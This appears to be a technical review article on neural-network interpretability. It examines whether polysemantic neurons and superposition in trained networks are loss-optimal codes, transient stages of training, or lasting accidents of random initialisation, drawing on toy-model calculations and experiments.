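# Are hard-to-interpret representations optimal solutions or artifacts of training?

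## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network computes with layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the network does its task well, so engineers who understand the procedure still don't know what the network has learned. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find this out, largely by working out what the activations inside a trained network stand for.

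The work would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, as some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves of one orientation and to little else. They also describe neuron 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When an algorithm built images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, the images showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that all of these share.

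Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features of the input. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine those one at a time. Olah and colleagues hoped to solve this by either "unfolding" a finished network into pure features or training networks that never develop polysemantic neurons. Which approach deserves the effort depends on why training produces these neurons, and researchers have not settled that.

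### Features, directions and overlap

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The second, any property that people understand, would leave out properties nobody has noticed yet, such as a chemical structure that a network may rely on to predict how proteins fold. The paper leans towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal test, in which strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the matching behaviour. Most usage treats a feature as a property of the input that a network represents and that one can usually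 model as a direction.

A layer of *m* neurons produces *m* numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in an *m*-dimensional activation space. Each feature has its own direction in that space, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input: *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … A later layer can recover a feature by projecting *h* onto the feature's direction. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and a monosemantic neuron is an axis along which exactly one feature lies.

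Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. An *m*-dimensional space has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features must overlap. Reading one of them then also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input, an error called interference. Interference can be small because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It also does no harm while the other feature is absent, so the harm depends heavily on feature sparsity, meaning how rarely a feature is active in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for overlap, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less overlap.

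*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability *p* of being present. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, and it reads a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. This fails only when both are present, which happens with probability *p*². They then cancel to give *h* = 0, and both are read as absent, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and always report the second as absent, which has an expected squared error of *p*. Sharing the dimension therefore has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature appears on one input in a hundred, sharing has one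 fiftieth of the error.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition implies polysemanticity, because if features outnumber neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with two features and two neurons. When each feature lies on its own axis, both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees changes one neuron's activation to (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and the other's to (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and projecting onto either direction recovers its feature exactly. Rotating back restores the original code.

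How surprising such a rotation would be depends on where in the network it occurs. In many layers, each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. This makes the axes special and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Other parts of a network have no such function. One example is the residual stream, the shared channel through which the layers of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) pass information. One could rotate its axes in any way and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the network computes. Mixed axes are therefore expected there and reveal little about how the network packs its features.

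The two conditions also need different fixes. A change of coordinates undoes a rotated code without losing anything. No change of coordinates can make more than *m* directions perpendicular in *m* dimensions, so the features in a superposed code can become perpendicular only if the network drops some of them or gains width. Counting mixed neurons does not show which condition a network is in. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Some neurons may only appear mixed, since *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate such a neuron sometimes just share a word form, like the two senses of "bank".

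### Training, and two tools for following it

Training loss measures how badly a network does on its training examples, and test loss measures the same on examples held back from training. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that lower the training loss. It can end in a local minimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. Weight decay shrinks all weights toward zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if the changes that lower the training loss keep counteracting the shrinkage. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training.

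To look for features that do not lie along neurons, researchers often train a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its number on the list. The SAE's loss penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the list, so it learns to rebuild each activation from only a few directions. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a direction and try to name the feature it represents. A dictionary fitted to one checkpoint works poorly on another, because the directions drift during training. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which avoids this problem by sharing one list among several layers or models while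 keeping a separate dictionary for each. If a feature's direction is long in one model's dictionary and close to zero in another's, the feature is present in the first model and missing from the second.

Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and most of those were not immediately interpretable. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the same method to checkpoints of a single training run to follow features as they emerge and change. Both tools rely on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions, and how far we can trust these tools is a separate problem.

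### Three answers

Discussions of how mixed neurons arise usually offer two explanations, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) presents both. In the classic account, the data contain more features than the network has neurons, so some features must share a neuron. In the alternative, the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but the random starting weights happen to assign two features to the same neuron and training strengthens the overlap. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity and treats the two explanations as compatible. Both explain how a mixed code arises, but neither settles whether it would survive more training. That question raises a third possibility.

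The code may be optimal, meaning that no other code does better given the network's width, its data and its loss. The main support for this view comes from Elhage and colleagues, who showed that small artificial networks begin to overlap their features as those features become sparse.

Or the code may be transient, meaning that further training removes it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. The networks first memorised their training examples and then gradually built a general method. Weight decay removed the memorising parts only after that. This left a circuit, a set of parts and connections that carries out one task, and the researchers could work out its algorithm in full.

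The remaining answer is that the code is a suboptimal accident that persists because training cannot get out of it. Incidental polysemanticity is one candidate. Another is the fractured entangled representation, in which one concept is split into separate pieces and unrelated concepts affect one another. Different answers can apply to different parts of the same network. A single layer could hold some features that overlap because the overlap is useful and others that overlap by accident.

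### Optimal under which constraints

A code can only be called optimal relative to what the network was free to vary. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of overlap as an improvement over the best perpendicular code of the same width, for a fixed distribution of features and a fixed class of readouts. In their two-feature example, the benefit depends on both the width and the readout. If the layer has a second neuron, storing the features separately brings the error to zero, so overlap has no benefit. With one neuron and a linear readout, half the variance of each feature stays unexplained however sparse the features are. The total error is then *p*(1 − *p*), the same as if the network stored one feature and guessed the average for the other. With a nonlinear readout, the same overlapping code does far better than the perpendicular one on the same data.

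The choice of loss matters just as much. Weight decay in effect penalises large weights, so adding it can change which code is best. A solution with low training loss can also still be poor. For example, the networks trained by Nanda and colleagues reached full accuracy on their training examples early but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through them.

None of these conditions depends on whether a human can read the code, so an optimal code may or may not be readable. When features are frequent, the small networks of Elhage and colleagues represent each of the most important features in its own dimension and drop the rest, which is both optimal and easy to read. If two features share a neuron by chance while other neurons are unused, the code is accidental and hard to read. If a readable and an unreadable code reach the same lowest loss, the unreadable one is optimal in the strict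 sense, but the network has it because of its random start, not because it is optimal. It therefore seems more sensible to count such a code as an accident.

Nobody can compute the lowest possible loss for a large network and compare the trained network's loss with it, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from changing the training conditions and checking the results against what each answer predicts.

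| If the code is | Longer training | Wider network | Stronger weight decay | New random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimal | the mixing stays | sharing ends once there are neurons enough for the features | the best code shifts, in no fixed direction | same loss and same degree of mixing, perhaps on other neurons |
| transient | the code becomes readable, perhaps long after the training loss levels off | no firm prediction | earlier and fuller clean-up; little or none without any decay | different clutter on the way, similar readable end |
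| a lasting accident | no change once training has settled | fewer chance collisions, but some even with neurons to spare | no reliable repair | the amount of mixing varies, and some starts end up cleaner |

Longer training is the simplest test of the transient answer, though a negative result is never quite final because someone can always propose training for longer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a mechanism for the weight-decay prediction. It argues that on large enough datasets a circuit that generalises is more efficient than one that memorises, so weight decay strengthens the generalising circuit and weakens the memorising one. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues saw no late generalisation when they trained without regularisation, the general term for penalties such as weight decay. But *What Causes Polysemanticity?* lists regularisation among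 the causes of incidental mixing, so we shouldn't expect every penalty to make a network easier to interpret.

Widening a network is a weak test of whether mixing is optimal or accidental, because both explanations predict less mixing in a wider network and disagree only once neurons outnumber features. Nobody knows how many features real images or text contain, and a wider network may store more of them. The definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues prefer also guarantees the hoped-for separation in a large enough network, because it includes anything to which such a network would dedicate a neuron.

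Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's loss unchanged, so even an optimal code will put the same features on different neurons from one run to the next. Comparisons between random starts should therefore use the loss and the degree of mixing. Barez and colleagues recommend repeated runs from different random seeds to separate properties of the training setup from accidents of a single run. If two runs reach the same loss with very different amounts of mixing, the loss did not require the mixing. If the run with less mixing has the lower loss, the other network learned a worse code than it could have.

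## Theory: when overlapping codes give the lowest loss

The case for overlap being optimal comes mainly from networks small enough that one can write down and compare the loss of each competing code. Most of this work uses a toy model from Elhage and colleagues, in which a network compresses *n* feature values, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, into a hidden layer of *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstructs them. Each value is usually zero and otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

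The network's weights form a table *W* whose row *w*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*. The hidden activation *h* combines these directions as before. To read feature *i* back, the network projects *h* onto *w*ᵢ, adds an adjustable constant *b*ᵢ called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. Replacing negatives with zero is the ReLU function, so the full output is ReLU(*Wh* + *b*). The loss is the sum of the squared differences between output and input for each feature, with more important features weighted more heavily.

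### Two features in one dimension

The earlier example has one dimension and two independent, equally important features, each active with probability *p*. In this model, an active feature's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of always being 1.

A dedicated code gives the dimension to one feature and recovers it exactly. The network's best output for the other feature is its mean, so the expected squared error is that feature's variance. The mean is *p*/2 and the mean square is *p*/3, so the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

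The shared code is again *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, with both biases at zero, so the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). It fails only when both features are active. The output for the larger value is then too low by the smaller value, and the output for the smaller value is zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The square of the smaller value averages ∫₀¹ *t*² · 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active on a fraction *p*² of inputs, so the average loss is *p*²/3.

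The costs are equal when *p*/3 = 7*p*²/12, that is, at *p* = 4/7. Below that value the shared code is better.

| *p* | Dedicated code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.2700 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

At *p* = 0.1, the dedicated code's loss is a little over nine times the shared code's. The ratio is 1/*p* − 3/4, so it keeps growing as the features become rarer.

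As in the earlier example, sharing dimensions between features lowers the loss only because the readout is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues use known results on linear networks to show that a network without the ReLU never lowers its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions.

The calculation compares only two codes, and others exist. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the version without biases. It gives a third solution when features are frequent, in which both features point the same way, with weights of about 0.71, and the network outputs the average of the two for each. The loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, compared with *p*/3 for dropping a feature without a bias to supply its mean. When features are rare, this averaging code has a higher loss than the shared one because its loss is still roughly proportional to *p*.

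*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) extends the argument to any width. Suppose a code gives each of *m* features its own dimension, and each feature is active with probability *p*. Adding one more feature in the direction opposite to an existing one reduces the loss by an amount of order *p*. It adds error of only order *p*², because the two features interfere only when both are active. So if features are rare and independent, a code without overlap that leaves some of them out never has the lowest possible loss.

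Trained networks behave much as the arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions for twenty features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense data, the network stored only the five most important features. As the data became sparser, it stored more, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Sharing began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important. They also trained ten networks on two features at each combination of sparsity and relative importance, and mapped the results. The map has sharp borders between regions where the network drops the extra feature, stores it in a shared dimension, or gives it a dimension of its own.

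### Dividing up a limited number of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain these borders by treating dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and a dropped feature has 0. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

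A feature's marginal return is how much the loss falls when the feature gets a little more capacity. At the lowest loss, all features with partial capacity must have the same marginal return, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. If a feature's marginal return falls as its capacity grows, the best division spreads capacity over several features, which then overlap. If it rises, concentrating capacity lowers the loss more, so each feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

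Whether returns fall depends on the data and on the network's nonlinear function. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, with weights *v*ᵢ, using fewer neurons than there are features. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (|*w*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)².

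The first sum measures how poorly the network captures each feature's real effect, and the second measures interference. *k* is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which is large when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A higher *k* makes interference matter less relative to the first sum. When *k* is above 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve, returns diminish and features of medium importance share dimensions, while at 3 or below the all-or-nothing code is optimal.

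Sparse features pass this threshold easily. If a feature is active with probability *p* and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, then *k* = 9/(5*p*), which exceeds 3 whenever *p* is below 0.6. (The closeness to 4/7 looks like a coincidence, since the tasks differ.) Sparsity also widens the range of importance over which features share. At *p* = 0.1, the most important of these features can matter up to 8.5 times as much as the least important, and at *p* = 0.01, nearly 90 times.

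If *k* is exactly 3 and the features are equally important, every allocation that uses all the dimensions has the same loss, so a readable code does no better or worse than a mixed one.

Scherlis and colleagues also replace the squaring function with ReLU and with GeLU, a smoother variant of ReLU, in both their own model and that of Elhage and colleagues. All the resulting maps show an abrupt switch at mild sparsity and a region of sharing at greater sparsity, but the arrangements inside that region differ. In the reconstruction networks of Elhage and colleagues, features tend to form small groups, often opposite pairs, each perpendicular to the rest. A suitable rotation would give a pair a single neuron that represents only those two features. In the squaring network, all the sharing features form one large block, so some neurons respond to many of them under any rotation. Features overlap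 in both networks because this lowers the loss, but the code with small groups is much easier to interpret. Scherlis and colleagues therefore suggest that the choice of architecture could help control how polysemantic a network becomes.

### Weak and strong superposition

Real features also differ in how often they occur, and there are many more than twenty of them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained reconstruction networks on 1,000 features, and larger ones on 10,240. In most runs, the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature was proportional to 1/*i*^α, so frequencies fall off more steeply when α is larger. By default, each input had an average of one active feature.

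A training setting called γ was used to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data. A positive γ is ordinary weight decay. A negative γ instead pushes the length of every row toward 1, so short rows grow. The outcome measure was φ½, the fraction of features whose rows are longer than one half.

Strong enough decay brought φ½ down to about *m*/*n*, or roughly one feature per dimension. This is weak superposition, in which the network stores only the most frequent features, with little overlap between them. As γ fell below zero, φ½ rose to about 1, so every feature had a direction, which is strong superposition. Changing γ had these effects across all the frequency distributions tested.

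At equal width, the networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. This is a fairly direct test of whether overlap is useful, because the data, the width and the form of the readout stay the same. The loss measures only reconstruction error. With a penalty for large weights added, a code with fewer long rows may well be the best one, so the result doesn't mean that weight decay trapped the other networks in a poor solution.

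The two regimes also respond differently to width. In the weak regime, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. It equals their total frequency times 4/3, the mean square of an active feature in this data. A wider network lowers the loss only because it can represent the next few features in the ranking. If α is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, the loss falls in proportion to 1/*m*^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13 percent.

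In the strong regime the network leaves nothing out, and the loss comes from interference. Geometry limits how small this can be. Among ν directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap (the size of their dot product) of κ or more, where

κ = √((ν − *m*) / (*m*(ν − 1))).

With 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, κ is about 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. With 2,000 dimensions, it is about 0.022. The error depends on the square of the overlap, and κ² falls by about half, from 0.00098 to 0.00048. When directions greatly outnumber dimensions, κ² is close to 1/*m*, so the loss should be inversely proportional to the width *m*.

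The trained networks matched this well. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to 1/*m* raised to some power, and found powers of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different frequency distributions. When frequencies fall very steeply, with α above about 1.5, the power rises roughly as 2(α − 1), apparently because most of the remaining loss then comes from rare features that overlap heavily. They observed this rule in their experiments but have not derived it from a full solution of the model.

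### The evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same signs in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined the language model head, the final matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, but each row has only hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

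Even the shortest rows had non-zero length, which they take to mean that the models represent every token and so are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, with considerable scatter. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*. They evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted the loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models from an earlier scaling study, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published figures.

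There is solid evidence that the head has more token directions than dimensions, but the head's shape nearly guarantees this. The rows cannot all be perpendicular, and a token whose row had zero length would get the same score in every context. Liu and colleagues suggest that the standard training loss for language models may favour non-zero rows, which would explain why these models need no negative γ.

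The 1/*m* pattern is also weak evidence that the arrangement is optimal, because random directions in *m* dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/*m* too. In the toy networks, most overlaps were more even than random ones, which suggests that training arranged them. A mean squared overlap alone can't show that training arranged the overlaps in language models.

Tokens are not the kind of feature that most interpretability researchers look for inside a model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, and the toy model has no depth. If interference limits the loss, we would expect a fitted power near 1, but other mechanisms might also produce it.

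### From partial to full representation

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training rule determined whether superposition was weak or strong. Guo and colleagues studied the effect of changing only the width and the data. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with an average of 50 active on each input.

In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The represented features had directions of nearly equal length, while the directions of the others shrank to almost nothing. As the networks widened, they represented steadily more features until, at a critical width, they represented all of them. Guo and colleagues describe this as a continuous transition from a partial-representation phase to a full-representation phase.

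Leaving a feature out adds its variance to the loss, whatever the width. Storing it adds error from interference, which grows with the number of other active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. The transition happens where these two losses are equal, at a width proportional to *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features. In this experiment that expression is about 265, so the predicted transition is in the hundreds of dimensions even though there are 10,000 features.

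Well below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on width and grows in proportion to *E*. Well above it, the loss falls as 1/*m* and grows roughly with the square of *E*. Uneven frequencies raise the critical width because the network represents the rarest features last as width grows. They also lower the loss because the network gives frequent features more capacity.

At every width in the main experiment, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, as the argument from opposite pairs predicts. Partial representation is therefore not the same as weak superposition. The nearly clean codes in Liu and colleagues' weak regime seem to depend on weight decay, because reconstruction loss alone does not favor such codes when features are rare and independent.

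### Predictions for wider networks

For a fixed set of features, the theory predicts that widening a network reduces interference, but that superposition persists until there are as many dimensions as features. With 25,000 dimensions, 50,000 directions must still overlap, though κ is only about 0.0045.

Widening a network does not always reduce the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, provided that many more were available, so the ratio stayed the same. Guo and colleagues found that the ratio peaks near the critical width, then falls as *n*/*m* because there are no more features to add. A moderate increase in width could therefore be used entirely to store more features, leaving the neurons as mixed as before. Only a network that already represents every feature in its data should become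 steadily less crowded as it widens.

The effect of width also depends on what else changes with it. In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) starts from the finding that a language model's performance depends little on its shape if the number of parameters stays the same. If one of two such models has twice the width and a quarter of the layers of the other, it has half as many neurons in total. If equal performance means that both learned the same features, the wider model must represent twice as many features per neuron. But the sparsity of the features limits how tightly a network can pack them, and sparsity is a property of the data, so it is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either equally good models don't learn the same features, or superposition within single layers is not a complete theory.

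The argument also assumes that each feature appears in only one layer and that networks actually pack features as densely as the limit allows. If features recur across layers, or if the deeper model could have held more features, the conflict disappears. The argument is still a good reason not to expect a wider model to be less mixed when it is also shallower.

### How far the theory applies to real networks

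The advantage of overlap in the worked example depends on the features being independent, so that both are active with probability *p*². If they always appear together, with unrelated strengths, the shared code has a loss of *p*/3, which is worse than dropping one feature. Its loss is zero if they never appear together.

Features of real images and text are often correlated, so overlap will lower the loss for some pairs and not for others. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tend to make correlated features perpendicular, or place them side by side if there isn't enough room. With still less room, a network stores one direction that combines the two features and discards the difference between them. This code may be optimal, but nobody can recover the separate features from it.

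The theory also assumes that each feature is a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curved surfaces and some concepts span several dimensions. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions is less informative in these cases.

A more serious limitation is that the reconstruction model only stores its inputs, while real layers compute new features from old ones. Scherlis and colleagues' network computes squares but adds them all into a single output. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. When the data was sparse, the network shared neurons and handled more features than it could have without sharing.

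Later results, which Shi and colleagues review, suggest that computing in superposition is harder than storing features. If only a few features are active at once, the width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of their number. But Adler and Shavit proved that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth and numerical precision needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of outputs if it can be set up to compute any task in the family.

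Experiments on a simple computation support the same conclusion. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than one that computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to an unintended linear mixing term in the target, and it disappeared when they removed the term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean target. With squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. It spread its errors evenly across features only when they raised the error to a higher power, and with the fourth power each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. Squared error, which rewards overlap throughout the storage theory, therefore did not produce overlap in this computation. Perhaps sharing neurons would not have lowered the squared error here, or perhaps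 training failed to find a way of sharing them that would have lowered it.

The theory also assumes that the number of neurons is the limiting resource, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the limit is usually computation. If a network computed only the neurons active for a given input, splitting a mixed neuron into dedicated ones would add almost no computation, and superposition would probably no longer be optimal. Mixture-of-experts models are a step toward such networks because they run only some blocks of neurons on each input.

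Even where overlap lowers the loss, training may not find the best overlapping code. Elhage and colleagues had this problem in small models, so to get clean results for five features in two dimensions, they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a variant with ten features and five ReLU neurons, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the best. Typical solutions often resembled the best one, but many runs ended in worse arrangements. Large language models are not trained 1,000 times to select the best run, so some of the mixing in them may lower the loss, and the rest may remain because training stopped short of a better solution.

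## Toy experiments: entangled solutions where clean ones exist

To show that training can produce a mixed code when a clean one would work, researchers need a task with a known clean solution. The experiments that come closest use networks small enough to inspect completely. They differ in why training misses the cleaner or better solution and in whether more training would find it.

### Features that start on the same neuron

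Lecomte and colleagues, who proposed incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, explain their main experiment step by step in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. Their network resembles the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many neurons as features (*m* ≥ *n*) and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. With *w*ᵢₖ as the weight connecting feature *i* to neuron *k*, the total loss is

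Σᵢ [ (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |*w*ᵢₖ| ].

The first term pushes each feature's direction towards length 1. The second penalises interference, and the third is the L1 penalty, with strength λ.

One good solution gives each feature its own neuron, with a weight close to 1. Another puts two features on the same neuron, one with a weight close to 1 and the other with a weight close to −1. Their dot product is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the features don't interfere. The two solutions have exactly the same loss, including the penalty, so the random starting weights determine which one the network learns.

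Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. A weight therefore grows only if its size is above a threshold, λ/(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²). The length of the feature's weight vector, |*w*ᵢ|, stays close to 1 for most of training, and the threshold is then roughly 1 divided by the sum of the feature's absolute weights. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, the threshold is about 1/1.63, or 0.61, so only the largest weight grows. As the others shrink, the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. Lecomte and colleagues calculate that this takes a time proportional to 1/λ.

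Two features compete for the same neuron if both have their largest starting weight there, which happens with probability 1/*m*. Half the time the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, at least one of the weights drops to zero, and that feature has to use another neuron. If the signs are opposite, nothing separates the features and they share the neuron permanently. Each pair therefore ends up sharing with probability 1/(2*m*), and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

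*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/(2*m*) = *n*(*n* − 1)/(4*m*) ≈ *n*²/(4*m*).

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. For *n* features and *m* neurons, the formula *n*²/(4*m*) predicts about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, 16 with 1,024, and 4 with 4,096, even though the largest network has sixteen neurons for every feature. The number of polysemantic neurons in the trained networks followed the *n*²/*m* pattern, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate too. The agreement in the narrowest networks is better than one might expect, since the formula counts pairs of features instead of neurons and doesn't account for where the displaced features go.

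Avoiding overlap by widening the network therefore takes far more neurons than there are features. A network with 256 neurons has enough room to give each of 256 features its own neuron, but the expected number of shared neurons here falls below one only at about 16,000 neurons.

Longer training should not help either. To move to an unused neuron, a feature would at some point need weights of about 0.71 on both the old neuron and the new one. The reconstruction error would stay the same, but the penalty on that feature would be 41 percent higher. Every small step towards the clean code raises the loss, so the shared neuron is a local minimum.

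### How much depends on the penalty and the data

A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If features were active independently, a shared neuron would cause errors whenever both of its features were present, so the reader expected sharing to become much rarer or disappear. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the data matter, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, so chance should still decide most cases. They had not measured how the amount of sharing changes with co-occurrence.

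When there are neurons to spare, any co-occurrence of features makes the shared code worse than the clean one instead of equal to it. Training might still keep the shared code, because the penalty would still resist moving a feature that has already settled on one neuron.

The same reader asked why the experiment needs the penalty. Lecomte and colleagues answered that without it the hidden layer would have no privileged basis, so asking which features share a neuron would mean little. They acknowledge that L1 penalties are uncommon and are not the main reason individual neurons matter in modern networks. However, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues conclude that the work establishes the mechanism in stylised settings and also observes it in trained models. It is unknown how much of the mixing in large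 networks arises this way.

### Similar loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied networks in which features do occur together. They used 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so a typical input had eight active features. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover all 512 values. The hidden layer applied a ReLU, and its width could be set independently of the 64 numbers it received. They usually counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

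Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The final losses were nearly identical, but the neurons differed with the learning rate. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that just missed the threshold for counting as monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, and the researchers could not work out what algorithm those neurons implemented.

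For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, Lecomte and colleagues' formula would predict about 64 shared neurons, far more than the cleanest of these networks could have had. This fits the objection about co-occurrence, but the ReLU could also explain it. A hidden neuron with a ReLU cannot have a negative activation, so two features cannot share it by using opposite signs. The experiment changes both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

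The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive when unrelated features produce only a weak input. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1. No neuron activates at that value, so training cannot begin. To fix this, they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved them towards zero until some neurons became active. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it would not affect which solutions were minima. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no loss of performance. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained in each network, close to the number of input dimensions, and these mostly adjusted the network's confidence in its outputs.

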